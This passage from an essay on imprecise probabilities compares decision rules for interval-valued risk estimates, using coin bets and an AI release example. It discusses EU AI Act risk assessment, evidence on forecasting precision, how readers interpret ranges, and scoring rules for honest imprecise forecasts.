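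*Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) compares several rules for such cases. Its example is a choice between six bets on a coin whose probability of landing heads is between 0.28 and 0.7. The last column of the table below gives each bet's lowest and highest expected gain over that range.

| Bet | Gain if heads | Gain if tails | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
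| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 to 2.80 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 to 2.88 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 to 2.70 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 to 2.30 |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 to 2.78 |

Interval dominance rejects an option if its highest expected gain is below another option's lowest. It rejects only bet 4, whose expected gain is at most 2.30, because bet 5 always gains 2.35.

Maximality compares two options under the same distribution, as in the case of the second safeguard. It rejects option d if some option e has a higher expected gain under every distribution:

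lower E(e − d) > 0,

where E stands for the expected gain. This rule also rejects bet 6. Although the intervals for bets 1 and 6 overlap almost completely, bet 1 gains at least 0.02 more on average whatever the coin's true probability.

E-admissibility keeps an option only if it is best, or tied for best, under at least one distribution. Bet 2 is best if the probability of heads is below 0.4, bet 3 if it is between 0.4 and 2/3, and bet 1 if it is higher. Bet 5 is never best, so the rule rejects it along with bets 4 and 6. Maximality keeps bet 5 because no single bet beats it at every probability. Troffaes gives a further reason to reject bet 5. Choosing at random, with a 20% chance of bet 2 and an 80% chance of bet 3, has an expected gain of 2.40 whatever the coin's bias, which is more than bet 5 offers.

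Γ-maximin ("gamma-maximin") chooses the option with the highest lower expected gain, which is the best result in the worst case. It selects bet 5.

Hurwicz's criterion, named after an economist, mixes the worst and best cases. It gives each option the score

α × lower E + (1 − α) × upper E,

where α is the weight on the worst case. In this example it selects bet 2 if α is below 1/7, bet 3 if α is between 1/7 and 5/6, and bet 5 if α is higher.

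Interval dominance, maximality and E-admissibility can each leave several options to choose from. As the credal set shrinks, the number of options left falls or stays the same, and with a single distribution only those with the highest expected gain remain. Γ-maximin usually selects one option even when the analyst has no information.

### Too strict or too permissive

One objection to Γ-maximin is that it ignores most of the credal set. Suppose releasing the model in the running example earns $30 million, serious harm would cost $1 billion, the second safeguard costs $5 million, and withholding the model earns nothing.

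| Option | Expected gain | Best if the risk without the second safeguard is |
|---|---|---|
| Release as it is | −$42m to $29m | below 1% |
| Release with the second safeguard | −$11m to $24.5m | between 1% and 5% |
| Withhold | $0 | above 5% |

Γ-maximin recommends withholding the model, because both kinds of release lose money if the risk is at its upper bound of 7.2%. New evidence could change the recommendation only by changing that bound. In the coin example, the rule selects a bet that is not the best choice under any distribution. A defender can reply that a worst-case rule is appropriate when the harm is irreversible and falls on people who had no say. Troffaes accepts the rule for someone who is interested only in the most pessimistic solution.

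E-admissibility has the opposite weakness. It rejects none of the three options, because each is best under some distribution. An executive who wants to release the model and a regulator who wants to stop it can both cite the rule. This may be the correct result if the evidence doesn't favour any option, but somebody still has to choose. Elga notes that Levi's own theory adds conditions that depend on the person's values. A company might, for example, pick the E-admissible option with the best worst case.

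Hurwicz's criterion always gives an answer, but it needs an exact α. In the release example, the top-ranked option is to release the model as it is if α is below about 0.13, to add the second safeguard if α is between 0.13 and 0.69, and to withhold the model if α is higher. An analyst who rejected a point estimate as arbitrary may find a weight of 0.5 no easier to justify.

Elga makes a similar objection to the "midpoint rule", which replaces an interval with its middle value. If the probability of an event lies between 10% and 80%, then under this rule a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens is worth exactly $45. Someone who thinks the evidence is too vague to support a probability of 45% should be just as suspicious of that price. Midpoints can also mislead in a network, where the midpoint of the bounds on harm is 3.65%, more than twice the 1.75% calculated from the midpoints of the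 inputs.

### When one choice follows another

The strongest philosophical objection to intervals concerns sequences of choices. Elga gives an example of two bets that together guarantee $5, both of which someone with a wide interval may refuse. He considers several ways to avoid this and rejects each one.

One way to rule out refusing both bets is to let each choice narrow the interval, so that refusing the first bet commits the person to a higher probability that the hypothesis is true. Elga objects that choosing a raincoat would then make someone more confident of rain, although the choice is no evidence about the weather. Another way is to require people to follow a plan, so that someone who refuses the first bet must accept the second. Elga imagines Sally, who cares only about money. After refusing the first bet, she faces the same possible gains and losses from the second as if nobody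 had offered her the first. He concludes that rationality cannot require her to accept the second bet after refusing the first, yet allow her to refuse it if it were the only bet offered.

In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) concedes that his argument from two years earlier does not rule out Γ-maximin. In *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, Mahtani (2016) works through the calculation for an interval from 0.1 to 0.8.

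1. If someone has accepted the first bet, accepting the second guarantees $5, while refusing it leaves a worst-case expected loss of $5. The person will accept.
2. If someone has refused the first bet, accepting the second has a worst-case expected loss of $7.50, while refusing it costs nothing. The person will refuse.
3. Someone who foresees this knows that the first choice is really between a certain $5 and nothing, and so accepts both bets.

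The same person would refuse either bet if it were the only one on offer. Mahtani doesn't find this inconsistent, because the second bet is risky on its own but removes all the risk for someone who already holds the first.

Several other philosophers defended intervals against Elga, including Jake Chandler in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp*. *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (Bradley and Steele, 2014) argues that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions.

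Mahtani is not convinced by defences that depend on foresight. She argues that people with imprecise probabilities bet unpredictably, so they can't count on knowing their own later choices. These defences also fail for permissive rules such as E-admissibility, which allow either response to the second bet. Unpredictability seems less of a problem for an institution than for a person, because a regulator that publishes its rule and applies it to every case can predict its later decisions fairly well.

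Γ-maximin has a different problem with sequences of decisions, since it can require someone to pay to avoid information. Suppose the owner of the earlier ticket, which pays a dollar if a fair coin matches a coin of unknown bias, can exchange it for 40 cents either before or after looking at the fair coin. Without looking, the owner values the ticket at 50 cents and keeps it. After looking, the lower probability of a match is zero, so under Γ-maximin the owner must accept the 40 cents. Someone who foresees this would pay up to 10 cents not to look. A safety regulator that avoided free test results for this reason would be hard to defend. The ticket's owner could commit in advance to keeping it whatever the coin shows, but would then have to override Γ-maximin after looking.

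### The extra work

Interval dominance requires a lower and an upper expected gain for each option, or 2n calculations for n options. Maximality requires a calculation for each ordered pair of options, or n² − n. With 20 options, that is 40 calculations against 380. Troffaes suggests using interval dominance first to remove the clearly inferior options with few calculations, because it never removes an option that the stricter rules would keep.

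This shortcut isn't reliable when decisions follow one another. Analysts usually solve such problems by dynamic programming, which starts from the last decision and works backwards, discarding inferior options at each step. Dynamic programming can save an exponential amount of work, but Troffaes notes that it cannot be used with interval dominance.

The best decision can be hard to compute even when every probability is exact. An influence diagram is a Bayesian network with added nodes for decisions and for the value of outcomes. Solving it means finding the best strategy, which specifies an action for each situation the decision-maker might observe. If one yes-or-no decision depends on ten earlier yes-or-no results, there are 1,024 possible situations and 2¹⁰²⁴ strategies. Analysts can reduce this number by limiting which earlier results each decision may use.

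*Algorithms and Complexity Results for Discrete Probabilistic Reasoning Tasks* (Mauá, 2013) shows that finding the best strategy generally remains NP-hard even then. It takes polynomial time if the diagram has no loops, every variable is yes-or-no, and the payoff depends on one variable. Dropping any of these conditions makes the problem NP-hard. A strategy provably close to the best can still be found in polynomial time if the treewidth and the number of values per variable stay below fixed limits.

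The thesis also describes how to convert this problem into finding bounds in a credal network, and vice versa. Choosing a corner of a credal set resembles choosing an action, so software for one problem can help with the other. An analyst whose model contains both intervals and decisions has to search over corners and actions at once. This is trivial for the three release options above, but it could become a serious obstacle in a plan that covers many tests and staged releases.

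### What European rules ask for

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, leaves most of these choices to the companies. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the code's drafters said they expected only about 5 to 15 companies to fall under its part on severe, large-scale risks.

The part of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) requires companies to estimate both the probability and the severity of harm. A company may express these estimates in words such as "moderate", as a probability distribution, or as ranges for the probability and the damage in euros. A probability estimate of 0.1% to 7.2% would therefore be in an acceptable format. The code does not specify which end of the range to compare with a limit. Companies define their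 own risk tiers, which must refer to the model's capabilities and may also use risk estimates.

Under the code, a company may proceed only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. An interval that contains the limit doesn't establish this, so the code would seem to require the company to restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The code's recitals also endorse the precautionary principle when scientific data don't yet allow a complete assessment, which favours using the upper bound.

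Companies must also include a "safety margin" and report its details, but they choose its size. In the running example, the margin would have to multiply the point estimate of 1.75% by about 4 to be as strict as using the upper bound.

The margin must account for several uncertainties, including later improvements in the model's capabilities, evaluations that fail to bring out its full abilities, and attackers who get around its safeguards. The interval for S already allows for successful attacks, so adding a margin for them to the upper bound could count the same uncertainty twice. But the running example doesn't represent improvements after the assessment, so the company would need a margin for them even if it used the upper bound.

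The EU AI Act often relies on companies to assess the risk of their own AI systems. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, find that neither the Act's impact assessment nor later guidelines from the European Commission give a method for calculating risk. A cautious assessor could use the upper confidence bound on the probability of harm, while one wanting to avoid unnecessary regulation could use the lower. Companies that can choose have an incentive to pick whichever interpretation puts their systems in a lower risk category, which the paper calls "risk hacking". In the running example, a company that used the lower bound would report a risk of 0.1%, which is under the 1% limit.

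The definition of the event also leaves room for risk hacking. Suppose each conversation with an AI system has a probability of between 1 and 10 in a billion of causing serious harm, independently of the others. If the system has 100 million conversations a year, the probability of at least one serious harm that year is between 9.5% and 63%. A limit of 1% therefore means little until the regulator specifies whether it applies to a conversation, a release or a year.

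Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations of probability. They also warn that using observed frequencies gives companies a reason to collect little data, because a harm that nobody has yet observed gets a probability of zero. Limiting the upper bound of the probability would reverse this incentive. Walley's formula with s = 2 puts the probability of a harm between 0 and 17% if it has not occurred in 10 trials, and between 0 and 0.2% if it has not occurred in 1,000. The lower bound is zero in both cases, so limiting it would give companies no reason to test further.

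## Do ranges tell readers honestly what is unknown?

A company that reports a 1.75% risk of serious harm may be claiming knowledge that nobody has. The interval from 0.1% to 7.2% avoids that claim, which is the main reason to call it more honest. But a range can mislead too. Its author may know more than it reveals, readers may misunderstand it, and a wide enough range can never turn out to be wrong. The honesty of a range therefore depends on three questions that people can test separately:

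1. Does the report match what its author knows?
2. Do readers understand it?
3. Can anyone check it, or do authors gain by distorting it?

### What do authors know?

An analyst might report that a safeguard fails with a probability between 0.1 and 0.4, but think 0.25 much more plausible than 0.4. The range is true but leaves out that opinion. An analyst with no such opinion who reports exactly 0.25 makes the opposite mistake of implying more knowledge than they have. Which mistake matters more depends on whether the extra detail in people's estimates carries any information.

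Many foreign policy analysts think a precise probability tells readers no more than a rough one. The intelligence scholar Mark Lowenthal asked what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction". *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) quotes him and tests this view with 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015 in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The 380 questions included whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date.

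They measured errors with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 60% forecast scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. They then divided the scale from 0% to 100% into equal bins, moved each forecast to the middle of its bin, and scored it again. With three bins, for example, forecasts of 70% and 95% both become 83.3%. If the lost detail were meaningless, the scores should not get worse.

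| Forecasters | Average increase in error with two bins | With three bins | With seven bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 31.4% | 11.8% | 1.9% |
| Untrained, working alone | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% |
| Trained, working in groups | 48.6% | 17.8% | 3.3% |
| Superforecasters (the top 2% each year) | 562% | 236% | 40% |

The detail was informative, even for untrained people. The percentages for superforecasters are so large partly because their errors were small to begin with. Adding 0.02 to their median score of 0.032 raises it by 63%, while adding 0.02 to the untrained forecasters' median of 0.162 raises it by only 12%.

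This is good evidence that people who say they can give only a rough range may know more than they think. But it comes from forecasters who could learn from their results. They made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed, and no question took several years to settle. Nobody has a comparable record of forecasting AI catastrophes, and precision helped the least skilled forecasters least.

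The results for small probabilities are the most relevant to catastrophic risk. When Friedman and colleagues rounded all forecasts below about 14% to the middle of that range, roughly 7%, the average error rose by 3.4% but the median error fell slightly. Under a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, both the average and the median improved. Many ordinary forecasters had apparently been too sure that unlikely events would not happen. Superforecasters lost much accuracy from the same rounding, so an exact figure such as 1.75% may be of little use unless it comes from someone with an excellent record.

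Rounding also differs from reporting a credal interval. Friedman and colleagues replaced each range with its midpoint because that is the average if the probability is equally likely to lie anywhere in the range. A credal interval doesn't imply that its values are equally likely, and a regulator who looks only at the upper end never uses the midpoint. The study therefore measures what is lost when people who have an opinion must report it coarsely, but not what is lost when someone reports a range because they have no opinion about the values inside it.

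An analyst should ask experts for a best guess as well as a range when tests can settle the input within weeks, as they can for the safeguard's failure rate. The analyst can then tell from the experts' record whether their best guesses add anything to the ranges.

### What do readers take from a range?

Ordinary words are a poor alternative to either kind of number. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff put the chance of success at about 30%, but told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success". According to Friedman and colleagues, Kennedy took this to mean the odds were favourable. Printing a numerical definition next to such words should help, but people often ignore the definition, as Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) point out in *Verbal probabilities*.

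Numerical ranges seem to do better. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments and one on the BBC News website, with 5,780 participants in all. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Another also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third read that the true figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

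| Compared with the estimate alone | Adding a range | Adding a verbal warning |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | up 0.45 | up 1.17 |
| Trust in the number | down 0.17 (not significant) | down 0.75 |
| Trust in the writers | no real change | down 0.28 |

The figures are in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual answers vary. Readers noticed the uncertainty in both formats, but only the vague wording clearly reduced their trust. Trust fell slightly with the range, and the drop was close to statistically significant, so we can't rule out that ranges reduce trust too. Across all five experiments, van der Bles and colleagues found a small loss of trust, mostly from verbal warnings.

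In their second experiment, some participants saw a range half as wide as the original and others saw one twice as wide, but the width had no significant effect on how uncertain the number seemed to them. If that holds for risk estimates, a range of 0.1% to 7.2% would seem about as uncertain to readers as one of 1.5% to 2%. It may not hold, because the effect of width only narrowly missed significance. Even the widest range also extended only about 10% either side of the estimate, and readers might be more likely to notice the width of a range whose upper end is 72 times its lower end.

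These readers were also judging present or past facts, and they always had a central estimate. The bounds from a credal network concern the probability of a future event and come without a central estimate. Dieckmann, Mauro and Slovic (2010) studied a closer case in *The Effects of Presenting Imprecise Probabilities in Intelligence Forecasts*. In three studies, they gave people mock intelligence forecasts with a written account of the evidence and a probability, and tested the effect of presenting that probability as a range. In one study, participants thought a range was more useful for decisions when the probability was high, and a single number more useful when it was low. Most estimates of catastrophic AI risk are low, so readers may prefer a single number even if nobody can justify one.

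It is less clear which value readers settle on within a range. They might take the middle, assume the worst, or treat every value as equally likely. Van der Bles and colleagues cite research on climate change and American gun laws in which people's prior beliefs affected how they thought probability was distributed across an ambiguous range. This suggests that an author can't assume all readers will interpret a range the same way. A developer and a campaigner could each read the interval from 0.1% to 7.2% as support for what they already thought.

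Readers can also interpret single numbers differently. *The Use of Narrative Evidence and Explicit Likelihood by Decisionmakers* (Dieckmann, Slovic and Peters, 2009) reports two studies of forecasts with explicit likelihoods, in which people who were less comfortable with numbers perceived higher risks. An author who publishes a range can prevent one misreading by stating whether the calculation gives more weight to any part of it.

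### Why is an honest range hard to reward?

Forecasters are more likely to be honest if honesty gets them the best score. The Brier score has this property for single numbers. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability p and reports q, the average penalty they should expect is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero when q = p. Someone who believes the probability is 0.25 expects a penalty of 0.1875 for reporting that belief and 0.21 for reporting 0.1. Statisticians call a score strictly proper if the honest report always has a better expected score than any other.

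Intervals are harder to score than single probabilities because the outcome is either 1 or 0, and neither lies within a range such as 0.1 to 0.4. One solution is to convert each range to a single number and score that, as *Assessment, Criticism and Improvement of Imprecise Subjective Probabilities* (2013) does for a medical expert system. But if that number is the midpoint, a range of 0.24 to 0.26 gets the same score as a range of 0 to 0.5. Scoring whichever end is closer to the outcome is worse, because a range of 0 to 1 always gets a perfect score.

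No scoring formula removes the difficulty entirely. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved in 2012 that there is no strictly proper score for imprecise probabilities, as Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler recount in *Scoring imprecise credences*. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) prove a version of this result in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*. They require an honest report to do at least as well, on average, as any other report under every distribution in the forecaster's credal set, and they show that only a score that treats all reports alike can meet this requirement.

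Someone who knows nothing about a yes-or-no event has the interval from 0 to 1, which includes the distribution that makes the event certain and the one that makes it impossible. For honesty to be their best choice under both, "0 to 1" must score at least as well as any other report, whether or not the event happens. Someone who believes the probability is exactly 0.25 therefore can't beat "0 to 1" with an honest report in either case. For honesty to be their best choice too, their report must match the average score of "0 to 1", which it can do only by getting the same score as "0 to 1" in each case. The score then can't be used to distinguish a well-informed forecaster from an ignorant one.

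Joyce holds both that rational beliefs are those closest to the truth and that beliefs should often be sets. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use the theorem to argue that these two views are incompatible. Singh and colleagues draw a milder conclusion, that a forecaster with an interval often can't rank two possible reports, just as a person with an interval often can't rank two bets. They say the choice between reports must then depend on something outside the forecaster's beliefs, and they suggest using the preferences of whoever will act on the forecast.

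### Scores that involve the decision-maker

Fröhlich and Williamson (2024) take this approach in *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*. They assume a decision-maker who applies the worst-case rule, Γ-maximin, to the reported set, and they score the forecast by the loss from the resulting decision. In the earlier release example, a launch earns $30 million and serious harm costs $1 billion. If the only alternative is to withhold the model, this decision-maker withholds it whenever the reported upper bound is above 3%.

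A report of 0.1% to 7.2% therefore gets the same score as a report of 0% to 100%, because both lead to withholding the release. The difference matters only for other decisions. If serious harm would cost $300 million, the limit would be 10%, and only the narrower range would permit a release. Fröhlich and Williamson show that a forecaster who doesn't know which losses the reader faces may need to report a set instead of a single distribution. They argue that evaluating an imprecise forecast requires a decision and a model of how the data arise.

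They also find that forecasts that lead to good decisions may not be calibrated, meaning that the uncertainty they express may not fit what happens. The two aims agree for precise forecasts, but the imprecise forecast with the best score need not be calibrated. A regulator who rewards ranges for being useful may therefore get ranges that are not calibrated.

Singh and colleagues propose paying the forecaster a fixed fee plus a share of the decision-maker's gains. This doesn't guarantee an honest report of both ends of the range if the forecaster knows exactly how the decision-maker will use it. Under a worst-case rule, for example, the decision may depend only on the upper end, so the forecaster loses nothing by misreporting the lower one. To address this, they propose that the decision-maker announce a lottery over several decision rules and draw one only after seeing the report.

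In a simple version, the decision-maker draws a fraction w between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. They then give a Brier score to the point that lies a fraction w of the way from the lower end of the range to the upper end. The table shows how much an inaccurate report worsens the score of a forecaster whose real interval is 0.1 to 0.4.

| Report | Average extra penalty |
|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.4 | 0 |
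| 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.0033 |
| exactly 0.25 | 0.0075 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.103 |

This scoring method penalizes both false precision and needless vagueness, which no fixed score could do. However, the calculation assumes that forecasters judge their own prospects by the same randomly drawn rule. For example, if w is 0.5, a forecaster with the interval from 0.1 to 0.4 must treat the event as having a probability of 0.25. Forecasters who considered only their own worst case would report exactly 0.4 instead.

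*Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, offers another way around the obstacle. The method keeps an ordinary proper score but collects every forecast the person considers acceptable, instead of just one. The rule of E-admissibility accepts an option if it is best under some distribution in the person's set. Someone who follows this rule and has the interval from 0.1 to 0.4 will accept every forecast in that interval and none outside it, so the acceptable forecasts reveal the interval exactly. The method depends on people candidly listing every forecast they accept, since an ordinary score applies to one forecast at a time.

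People who follow Γ-maximin accept only one answer. Under the Brier score, it is 50% if their interval contains 50%, and otherwise the end nearest to 50%. In the running example, they would report 7.2%, the upper bound on harm. A forecast of 50% could therefore come from someone who is confident that the chances are even or from someone who knows nothing.

Some machine-learning classifiers also give several possible answers when they are unsure, and the value of such an imprecise answer again depends on who will use it. *Evaluating credal classifiers by utility-discounted predictive accuracy* (Zaffalon, Corani and Mauá, 2012) derives a score for these classifiers with an objective part and a part that depends on the decision-maker's aversion to risk. Suppose a classifier answers "moderate or severe" and the truth is "severe". Guessing between the two would earn half credit on average, but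 someone who dislikes gambling would give the cautious answer more than half.

None of these scores is much use for judging a forecast of a single rare event. If serious harm has a probability of 1.75%, it will probably not happen, and a forecast of 0% will then score best. Fifty similar releases without serious harm would be more informative, because there would be only about a 2.4% chance of that if the risk were 7.2% per release. But fifty releases may not be similar enough to count as repetitions, and a company has to decide on the first release before it can observe the rest.

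### Who gains from a wide range?

Schervish and colleagues describe a bookmaker who has to quote prices for a ticket on an event to a gambler who already knows the result. If the bookmaker quotes one price for both buying and selling, the gambler can profit from any price between 0 and 1. If the bookmaker may quote two prices, he can safely offer to buy at 0 and sell at 1. These prices form the vacuous interval, and no one can tell from them what the bookmaker believes.

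An analyst whose critics will judge the forecast in hindsight faces a similar temptation to widen the range. Dieckmann, Mauro and Slovic found that people who looked back at one of the mock intelligence forecasts tended to blame its source less, and find it more credible, if it had given a range. This is reassuring for analysts who give honest ranges and fear looking incompetent. But analysts who widen a range purely to avoid blame may get the same benefit, and readers can't tell from a single outcome that they did so.

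How regulators use the range affects this incentive. If they compare the upper bound with a limit, a developer who widens the range upwards only makes approval harder. A campaigner who wants to stop the release has a reason to widen it upwards, and can do so while appearing modest about what is known. It therefore helps if no single party can choose both the range and the rule for using it.

Readers can also distort an honest range by repeating only part of it. A developer can accurately say that the risk may be as low as 0.1%, and a campaigner that it may be as high as 7.2%. A journalist who wants one figure may print the midpoint, 3.65%, which is misleading. Publishing the analyst's best guess next to the range, if there is one, makes this less likely. Otherwise, the summary should give both ends in the same sentence, so that nobody can quote one without visibly cutting the other.

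### When is a wide interval informative?

An interval is informative if it excludes something that a reader believed or that a decision depends on, and even a wide interval can do this. The bounds for the Sizewell nuclear station were wide but fell well below the limit. A range of 0.9% to 1.1% is much narrower, but it would not show whether a risk meets a 1% limit. Someone who feared a 20% risk learns a good deal from the bounds of 0.1% and 7.2%, provided they accept the graph and the inputs.

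The ends of a range should also depend on evidence. An analyst can check this by replacing one input with the interval from 0 to 1 and recalculating. If nobody knew anything about the probability of harm given a dangerous model and a failed safeguard, the bounds in the running example would widen from 0.1–7.2% to 0–24%. The original interval for that input therefore narrows the bounds, and critics know to question it. If removing all the evidence for an input leaves the bounds unchanged, the analyst shouldn't cite that evidence in support of them.

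Authors should be able to name, in advance, a result that would narrow the range or count against it. The interval from 0.1 to 0.4 for the safeguard's failure rate passes this test. If 110 of 200 independent attacks got through, the interval would almost certainly be wrong, because a failure rate of 40% would produce at least that many less than once in 10,000 times. No number of failures could count against an interval from 0 to 1, and an author who can't think of any observation that would change the range has probably declined to give an estimate.

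The only observations that could refute a range for an input like the probability of serious harm may come too late, so readers have to judge the range by its author's other ranges, on questions that have already been settled. Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012) observe in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* that forecasting research has effectively been limited to clearly defined events and numerical probabilities. Analysts who publish ranges for measurable inputs, such as the results of next month's safeguard tests, would start to build the missing track record, and readers would quickly see if their ranges were always too wide to be useful.
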